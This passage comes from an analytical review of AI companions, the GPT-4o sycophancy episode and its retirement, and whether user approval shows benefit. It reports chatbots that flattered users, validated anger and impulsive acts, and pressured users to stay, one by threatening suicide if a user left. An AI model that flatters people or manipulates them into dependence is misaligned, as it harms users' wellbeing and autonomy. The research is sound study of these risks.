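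Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend the idea to whole populations. In their simulation, each user has an assistant that keeps a record of the user's values and updates it gradually. The assistant pulls the user's values towards this record, while experience pulls them towards the values that suit current conditions. Suppose values lie on a line, the user is at 0.5, the record is still at 0.2, and conditions now favour 1. If each pull closes a tenth of the gap per step, experience moves the user up by 0.05 and the assistant moves her back by 0.03.

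The equations also show how far people fall behind when conditions change at a steady rate. If there is no random variation and everyone is in the same position, so that people don't pull one another in different directions, the assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of its pull and λ is how quickly it updates its record. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, people fall five times as far behind as they would without assistants. Raising λ to 0.4 reduces this to one and a half times. This is a milder version of the lock-in that the initial objective produces, because the record still changes, though slowly. Users may not notice the lag, since in the model they use the assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of date.

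Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. That follows in their model, but the model measures how well people do by how closely their values fit their surroundings. A widow near Calcutta who had learned to accept neglect would score well on that measure, and an assistant that held her to her earlier hopes would lower her score. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims with the model, and that it can sometimes be morally necessary to resist what a society is doing.

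## AI companions and the wish for more of them

Carroll and colleagues' model assumes that a system can change what its user wants. Researchers have used AI companions to test this assumption on people. A companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, either on a dedicated service such as Replika or a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 British adults and found that a third had used AI in this way in the past year.

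Psychologists distinguish wanting an experience (being motivated to seek it) from liking it (taking pleasure in it). The two usually go together, but people addicted to gambling or drugs may pursue them as hard as ever while enjoying them less. If AI companions had this effect, frequent use would be poor evidence that they benefit their users. On Heathwood's view, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if the desire involves genuine attraction, so satisfying a joyless craving might not benefit them at all.

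### Five versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to the model's internal calculations to make its replies warmer. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They made five versions, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The steered versions hardly changed when asked to, whereas users can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly or distant.

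In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a randomly chosen version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

In the main comparison, people rated the two warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the two colder ones after the first conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Slightly more than half of this drop came from higher ratings of the colder versions, and the rest from lower ratings of the warmer ones. People found both kinds equally helpful.

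Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" was 6.0 points higher with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-conversation trial, the chatbot's manner made no clear difference to this rating a month later.

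The warmer versions improved people's mood slightly more than the colder ones right after a conversation, though this advantage also shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on psychosocial health, which Kirk and colleagues assessed with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit, at least compared with talking to a colder chatbot for a month.

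Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5, and the most extreme warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about 0.3. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, which measure the appeal of warmth when it is highest. The myopic objective has this weakness because it accounts only for the next step.

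### Whether the chatbot created the want

Because people were randomly assigned to a version, the warmer manner itself must have raised their intention to seek companionship. This is more direct evidence of an induced preference than the feed experiments provide, since those mostly measured what people watched.

The participants might instead have learned that a companion is better company than they expected, which is a good reason to want one. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people predicted that their loneliness after fifteen minutes with a chatbot would average 44 on a 100-point scale, but afterwards they rated it at 34 on average. But one conversation should correct much of that mistake, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial a single conversation had no clear lasting effect. So learning probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The increase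 is also only in stated intentions, which people may not act on.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that attachment could create a cycle in which people who miss the chatbot seek more such companionship. Their evidence for this step is that people who felt sadder when the conversations ended also intended more strongly to seek companionship, but this correlation may arise because some people get attached easily and like the idea of an AI friend. Separation distress rose under every version of the chatbot, mostly in the final week, and some of it may have come from losing a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour.

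When the month-long trial ended, 44 percent of participants chose to stay and say goodbye to their chatbot, although they earned nothing extra for it. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial. This is better evidence of attachment than questionnaire answers, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so the trials may have attracted different people.

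### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's feelings changed over the month. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Wanting and liking both rose | 45.2% |
| Wanting rose, liking fell | 23.0% |
| Wanting and liking both fell | 18.1% |
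| Wanting fell, liking rose | 13.8% |

The 23 percent who came to want the AI more while liking it less showed what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency. Almost twice as many people grew in both wanting and liking, as they might with a new friend or a choir. The categories depend only on the direction of each person's trend, so they can group someone whose liking fell slightly with someone whose liking fell sharply. Even in the last week, people on average still found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones.

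Kirk and colleagues express the effect of the warmer manner as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for the warmer versions compared with the colder ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. For example, if 21 in 100 people showed the pattern with a cold chatbot, about 25 in 100 would show it with a warm one, and most of those 25 would have shown it even with a cold one.

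The number fell to 11 in a comparison between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. This difference of about 9 percentage points is probably closer to what happens when someone uses a real companion, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. But "harm" in both figures means wanting more and liking less, and the trial didn't find that the warmer versions worsened people's wellbeing.

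### Short relief and longer use

The case for AI companions rests largely on the idea that they relieve loneliness. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend fifteen minutes chatting with an AI, texting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They measured loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
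| Chatting with a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, although each of these two groups had only around 50 people. In another experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. Their loneliness also fell gradually from day to day, but so did that of people who only filled in the daily questionnaire. The companion seems to have relieved loneliness in each session without the relief building up over the week. A further experiment suggested that the companion worked mainly by making people feel heard, since a polite but impersonal assistant helped much less.

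These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no lasting benefit, because someone can feel better after every conversation and be no less lonely at the end of the month. A stranger is also a low standard for company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. Participants had briefly met their peers in person, which may have helped.

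*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants largely chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

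The randomized comparisons in Fang and colleagues' trial give mixed evidence on whether warmth is harmful. At the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health after a month than people who discussed policy.

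The only evidence over longer periods comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. They also measured time with people in the same survey as later chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't tell whether users saw friends less because of the chatbot or turned to it after friends had moved away.

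### Companions that discourage leaving

People's continued use of a companion is some evidence that it helps them, but weaker evidence if the companion makes it hard to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats.

Many users described conversations that never came to a natural end because every reply finished with another question. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, the chatbot said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete her app after her exams began to doubt the decision during the farewell conversation. Another tried to end her relationship with a possessive character, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She was frightened, even though she knew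 it wasn't a person.

Chen and Hiniker connect this behaviour to the companies' interest in keeping users. Their suspicion is reasonable, but interviews can't show what a company intended. A user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. The student was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell mainly as a companion. A chatbot could produce clinging messages because its developer rewarded long conversations or because it learned from many love stories. Interviews with sixteen people, recruited partly through online communities, also can't show how common such messages are. The woman with the exams recalled that her companion had once encouraged her to go out and talk to people.

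The intention may not matter much for the user. If she stays because she feels guilty about leaving, that doesn't show she enjoys the conversations. She is in a similar position to someone who keeps visiting a relative she dislikes, except that the chatbot, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings to hurt.

### A lonely person's contentment

Loneliness is an unusual measure of welfare because it partly depends on what a person wants. De Freitas and colleagues define it as a gap between the social connection someone has and what they desire. Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) similarly describe it as unchosen isolation and a lack of goods the person desires, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*

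A gap like this can close because a person gets more company or because she wants less. Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and lives alone, wants company five evenings a week and has it on one. If talking to an AI companion on the other four gives her the company she wanted, her loneliness disappears. It also disappears if she gradually stops caring about company and is content with one evening. The second change is much like Sen's case of the poor man who is satisfied because he has learned to expect little. Ruth might get the same score on a loneliness questionnaire in both cases.

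Researchers can look for the second change by measuring social contact as well as loneliness. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, participants on average became slightly less lonely and saw less of other people. This would fit their having come to need human company less, but it would also fit a trial that ran into a holiday, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

Ruth is also less obviously deprived if she no longer misses people. Hunger damages the body even of someone who has stopped complaining about it, but philosophers disagree about whether solitude is bad for someone who is happy with it. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good will say that Ruth lacks something important. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says companion chatbots can't be ideal friends because they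 can't care about anyone, at least for now. She adds that many human friendships aren't ideal either but are still useful or fun.

A preference theory gives a more practical test: whether Ruth would take something better if she could, as Baber thinks many deprived people would. If a neighbour invited her to dinner and she gladly left the companion switched off and went, that would suggest she had wanted people all along. Her satisfaction with the chatbot would then be real but limited, like satisfaction with coarse rice.

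Suppose Ruth has no human company available because she can't leave the house, her friends have died and her family lives abroad. The worry that a companion will take time away from people hardly applies to her. Her alternative is being alone, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment fifteen minutes alone made people lonelier. Breakey's defence of adjusting one's wants also fits her well, because she knows what she has lost and has no reason to expect it back. It would be strange to tell her that the companion did her no good because she would rather have had a friend.

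Two reasons for caution remain. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that companions can be very useful to isolated people, but cites studies in which heavy, emotionally dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. So the people with the most to gain may also face the greatest risk. Second, Ruth's contentment can't excuse anyone who owes her a visit, just as the painter's contentment couldn't excuse the council that ran buses she couldn't board. A care service that cancelled its visits because she seemed happy with her tablet would be relying on an adjustment it had helped make necessary.

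The company available to a person can also change. Ben is 23, and his colleagues ask him to the pub every Thursday. He prefers to go home to his companion, which always sounds interested in his day, and after a year his colleagues stop asking. He is now nearly as isolated as Ruth, and the companion may be the best company he has. Satisfying his wish for it could be good for him tonight, even if he would have been better off never acquiring that wish. Terlazzo's argument about the deaf teacher has the same form.

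The company that runs Ben's companion has little financial reason to send him to the pub. The philosopher Evan Arnet points out that demand for companions depends on the loneliness they relieve. Companions don't have to cause that loneliness, and a company might gain customers by helping people make friends. But it earns nothing from an evening a subscriber spends happily with somebody else, unless the subscription is already paid for.

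### When one company supplies the companion

In Parfit's example, the man with the drug promises ample supplies, but users of Character.AI had no such promise. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy and would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed its legal costs, after families sued over harm to young users, but also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs.

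For about seven weeks, people who had come to rely on a character didn't know whether it would still exist at the end of the year. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million for the platform. Adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 won't transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

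The buyer also gets a record of what users have confided. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy, and that they put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million. Users can delete their accounts or download their data, but downloading old conversations doesn't let them keep talking to the companion.

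Some of the attachment may carry over to another service. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a plain new chatbot once a week, and by the third week the participants saw it much as they saw their own companion. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, found that users of general-purpose chatbots try to rebuild a character elsewhere when a company changes the underlying model, and that they find such changes more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public. So a user can lose a companion even while the company stays in business and her account stays open.

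## ChatGPT users who asked for GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and thousands of users asked for it back. They said it had helped them and its replacement didn't. Their judgement is hard to assess because OpenAI had used people's approval to decide how its models should behave.

### The flattering update

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for over a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

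OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a chatbot's answers in training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she wants to leave her job to sell candles. It could candidly tell her that she would earn half as much, or flatter her by calling the plan brilliant. The main signal scores the candid answer at 0.9 and the flattering one at 0.5, but 60 percent of users would approve of the candid answer and 80 percent of the flattering one. If approval has a weight of 1, the candid answer totals 1.5 and the flattering one 1.3. Raising the weight to 3 puts the flattering answer ahead, 2.9 to 2.7.

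User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update, since users in small trials seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the trial results. It later said this was "the wrong call".

In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people like at first but soon regret. It helps less if the chatbot changes what satisfies people, because someone who has come to rely on praise may be satisfied with it for years.

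### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Developers could still use the model from their own software through OpenAI's API. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

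The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some things in GPT-4o. Free users didn't get the model back, so those who had become attached to it had to pay to use it again.

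OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models were warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage includes free users, who couldn't choose it. If 5 percent of users had paid accounts, the share of those users choosing GPT-4o each day would be 2 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that about 100,000 people a day were still using it.

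Users protested again, and some tried to recreate the model using the API. The campaign was still going in October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o is due to leave the API too on 14 January 2027.

### Did the users know what helped them?

On one reading, the users knew what helped them and OpenAI overrode their judgement. They had used GPT-4o for months, could compare it directly with GPT-5, and many were willing to pay for it. On another reading, training on approval had produced a model that people became attached to, and they took their attachment as proof that the model was good for them. OpenAI had made a similar inference in April, when it took users' approval in its trials as a reason to release the update.

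The April update is only indirect evidence for the second reading. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so it wasn't the one people missed in August. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and it said it used ratings to shape its models in general. Its two explanations don't make clear how much ratings had influenced the earlier versions. Approval isn't always misleading, since people also give a thumbs-up to useful answers, such as a clear explanation of a tax form.

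Researchers could test these readings well by letting a random half of the users keep GPT-4o for six months and comparing how both groups slept, worked and got on with other people. If those who lost it did worse even after the shock had passed, the users were probably right that it helped them. If the two groups did equally well and differed only in their wish for GPT-4o, attachment would be the better explanation. Kirk and colleagues found something like this second result in trials with warm and cold chatbots, but the trials lasted only a month and used people the researchers had recruited.

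OpenAI could also show people answers from both models without labeling them. If users who missed GPT-4o couldn't pick it out or didn't prefer it, they may have been missing its name and their history with it. If they did prefer it, that would show a real difference in the answers, though the difference could be flattery, which people can prefer even in a blind test.

Asking former users a year later would be of limited help. Some may say that they never needed GPT-4o and are better off without it. They may be right, or they may believe this only because they can no longer have it.

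### What the protesters wrote

Two studies analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) used 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written in the first days of the August protest. About 27 percent expressed a relationship with GPT-4o, such as friendship. About 13 percent described relying on it for practical purposes such as creative work, and 6 percent did both.

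The attachment explanation fits some of these people better than others. A designer who says GPT-4o gave her better ideas can compare the work she did with each model. The user who called their chatbot Rui and wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" made a claim that is harder to check. This user wanted a particular companion, so a friendlier version of GPT-5 might not have helped.

Lai also found that 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The posts that mentioned losing a choice weren't clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai thinks that being forced to switch turned private complaints into a protest about rights. That seems plausible, although people who write about losing a choice are likely to mention rights anyway.

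For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
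| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts. So far, Wu has checked its sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, with one other person and several AI models, and agreement was moderate to good. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so the most persistent campaigners count for more. People who had got used to GPT-5, or were relieved to be rid of GPT-4o, had little reason to use the hashtag. Both studies are good evidence of what the protesters wanted and why, but neither measured how they were doing with or without GPT-4o.

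Many protesters said newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each one five times with GPT-4o, the intermediate o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, and had an AI system score the replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
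|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the newer models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users who felt a loss of empathy were noticing a change from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one whose replies sometimes include too much.

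That goes further than their evidence, because no users took part. Their scoring system may not measure what users noticed, such as humour or rhythm. The scripted user also sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies, and doesn't have months of shared jokes to lose. The results do cast doubt on the idea that newer models give less sympathetic replies. They also suggest one reason a user could prefer the worse model, since someone who doesn't want to talk about being in danger may like a chatbot that fails to detect it.

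### Conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, gives more general evidence about approval. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. An AI system rated the conversations for their potential to have these effects.

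Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. And in a service with 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076 percent would be 76,000 a day.

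These figures measure the potential for disempowerment, not how often it happened. A doctor has this potential too, because she controls which drugs a patient can get and how he understands his illness, but whether she disempowers him depends on how she uses that control. The researchers also looked for signs of actual effects, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something often don't go back to tell the chatbot.

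In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief were also rated above average, while those with signs that the user had acted against their values were rated well below it. The last result is partly due to how those conversations were identified, because regret was one of the signs. Still, it suggests that ratings reflect only the harm people notice.

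The ratings can't show that people liked the worrying parts of a conversation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask for a verdict on their boyfriend may just be glad to get one. Training on approval also doesn't necessarily make answers more disempowering. The researchers tested the kind of model that developers use in training to predict which answers people prefer. When they picked the answer it scored highest from up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. But it didn't fall either, so this kind of training may not remove the problem.

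The study weakens the argument, whether a user or a company makes it, that a chatbot must be helping people because they rate it highly. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's users were wrong about the model.

### Overriding users for their own good

One of the protesters in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. This complaint about paternalism doesn't quite fit the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI said in January that it was retiring the model because few people used it and because it wanted to concentrate on improving newer ones. A company that drops a product for those reasons isn't overriding its customers for their own good, however much some of them liked it.

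A change in September 2025 fits the complaint much better. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The company had also presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5.

There is a reasonable case for switching models when someone may be in danger. In Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversation with a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising a crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The case is weaker when an adult wants to talk about her mother's death and has chosen which model to use.

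OpenAI could answer that its training helped shape that choice, so following it wouldn't simply be respecting her judgement. But this doesn't make OpenAI a better judge of what is good for her, and the company had misread its users in April. As in the feminist debate about women who accept subordinate roles, dismissing what people say about their own lives also discards information that others don't have. She may know, for instance, that she stops talking altogether when the chatbot starts recommending helplines.

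Some users already felt dismissed. In Wu's study, about 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional. An OpenAI employee had written in November that GPT-4o was poorly aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. Yet in its January announcement, OpenAI promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults".

### What OpenAI owed its users

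A company doesn't have to run a product forever because some people love it. But if it helped create their attachment and earned money from it, it has some responsibility for what happens when it withdraws the product. The man in Parfit's example would be acting much worse if he stopped supplying the drug without warning.

Advance notice is easy to defend whether GPT-4o was helping people or they had become dependent on it. People it helped needed time to find something else, and a sudden loss would probably hurt dependent users more. In August 2025, Willison relayed a similar point from the professor Casey Fiesler, who said that a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but that people who already rely on it can suffer if the advice stops without warning. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

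OpenAI gave individual users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. Subscribers had known since August that OpenAI was watching how many people used the model, but 15 days was still not much notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI, and developers are getting at least twelve weeks' notice of its removal from the API. A firm may well need more time to rebuild its software than a person needs to try a new chatbot, but it is less clear that it needs more time than someone who talks to GPT-4o every night needs to adjust to losing it.

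A gradual withdrawal might be easier for such a person. OpenAI could have limited GPT-4o to an hour a day and then to half an hour, while users tried a newer model. It could also have made GPT-4o slightly less warm each week, but it would have had to tell users, because otherwise the change would be another covert influence on what they want.

Whether to give users a choice is a harder question, because the two readings support different answers. If GPT-4o helped people, there is a good case for letting them keep it as long as enough of them pay. If it mainly kept them attached, offering it indefinitely would prolong the problem. OpenAI compromised by letting people adjust the warmth of its newer models. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

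In October 2026, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without its training data or methods. Others could then run it at no cost to OpenAI. This would protect users if OpenAI changed its mind about offering the model, but OpenAI could no longer correct it or switch it off, which matters if it often fails to notice that a user is in crisis. Keeping a copy in storage is a smaller step. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete retired models completely, and that at least one even "interviews" them before they are retired.

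In 46 percent of the posts that made a demand, users in Wu's study wanted OpenAI to account for its decisions, for instance by explaining major changes or responding to users' concerns. In about 42 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1 percent they wanted compensation or a similar remedy. Wu recommends that companies disclose major changes both while a model is in service and when they retire it.

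OpenAI had set a fairly good example in the spring of 2025, when it described the new reward signal and admitted that it had relied on misleading trial results. It disclosed much less when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. Altman had said in August that people's attachment to particular models made him uneasy, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports, and in February he called relationships with chatbots something "we got to worry about more". But in the announcement OpenAI didn't mention reliance or say how much users' approval had shaped GPT-4o. Users who learned how much it had might have decided that they had been enjoying flattery, or they might have wanted the model back just as much.
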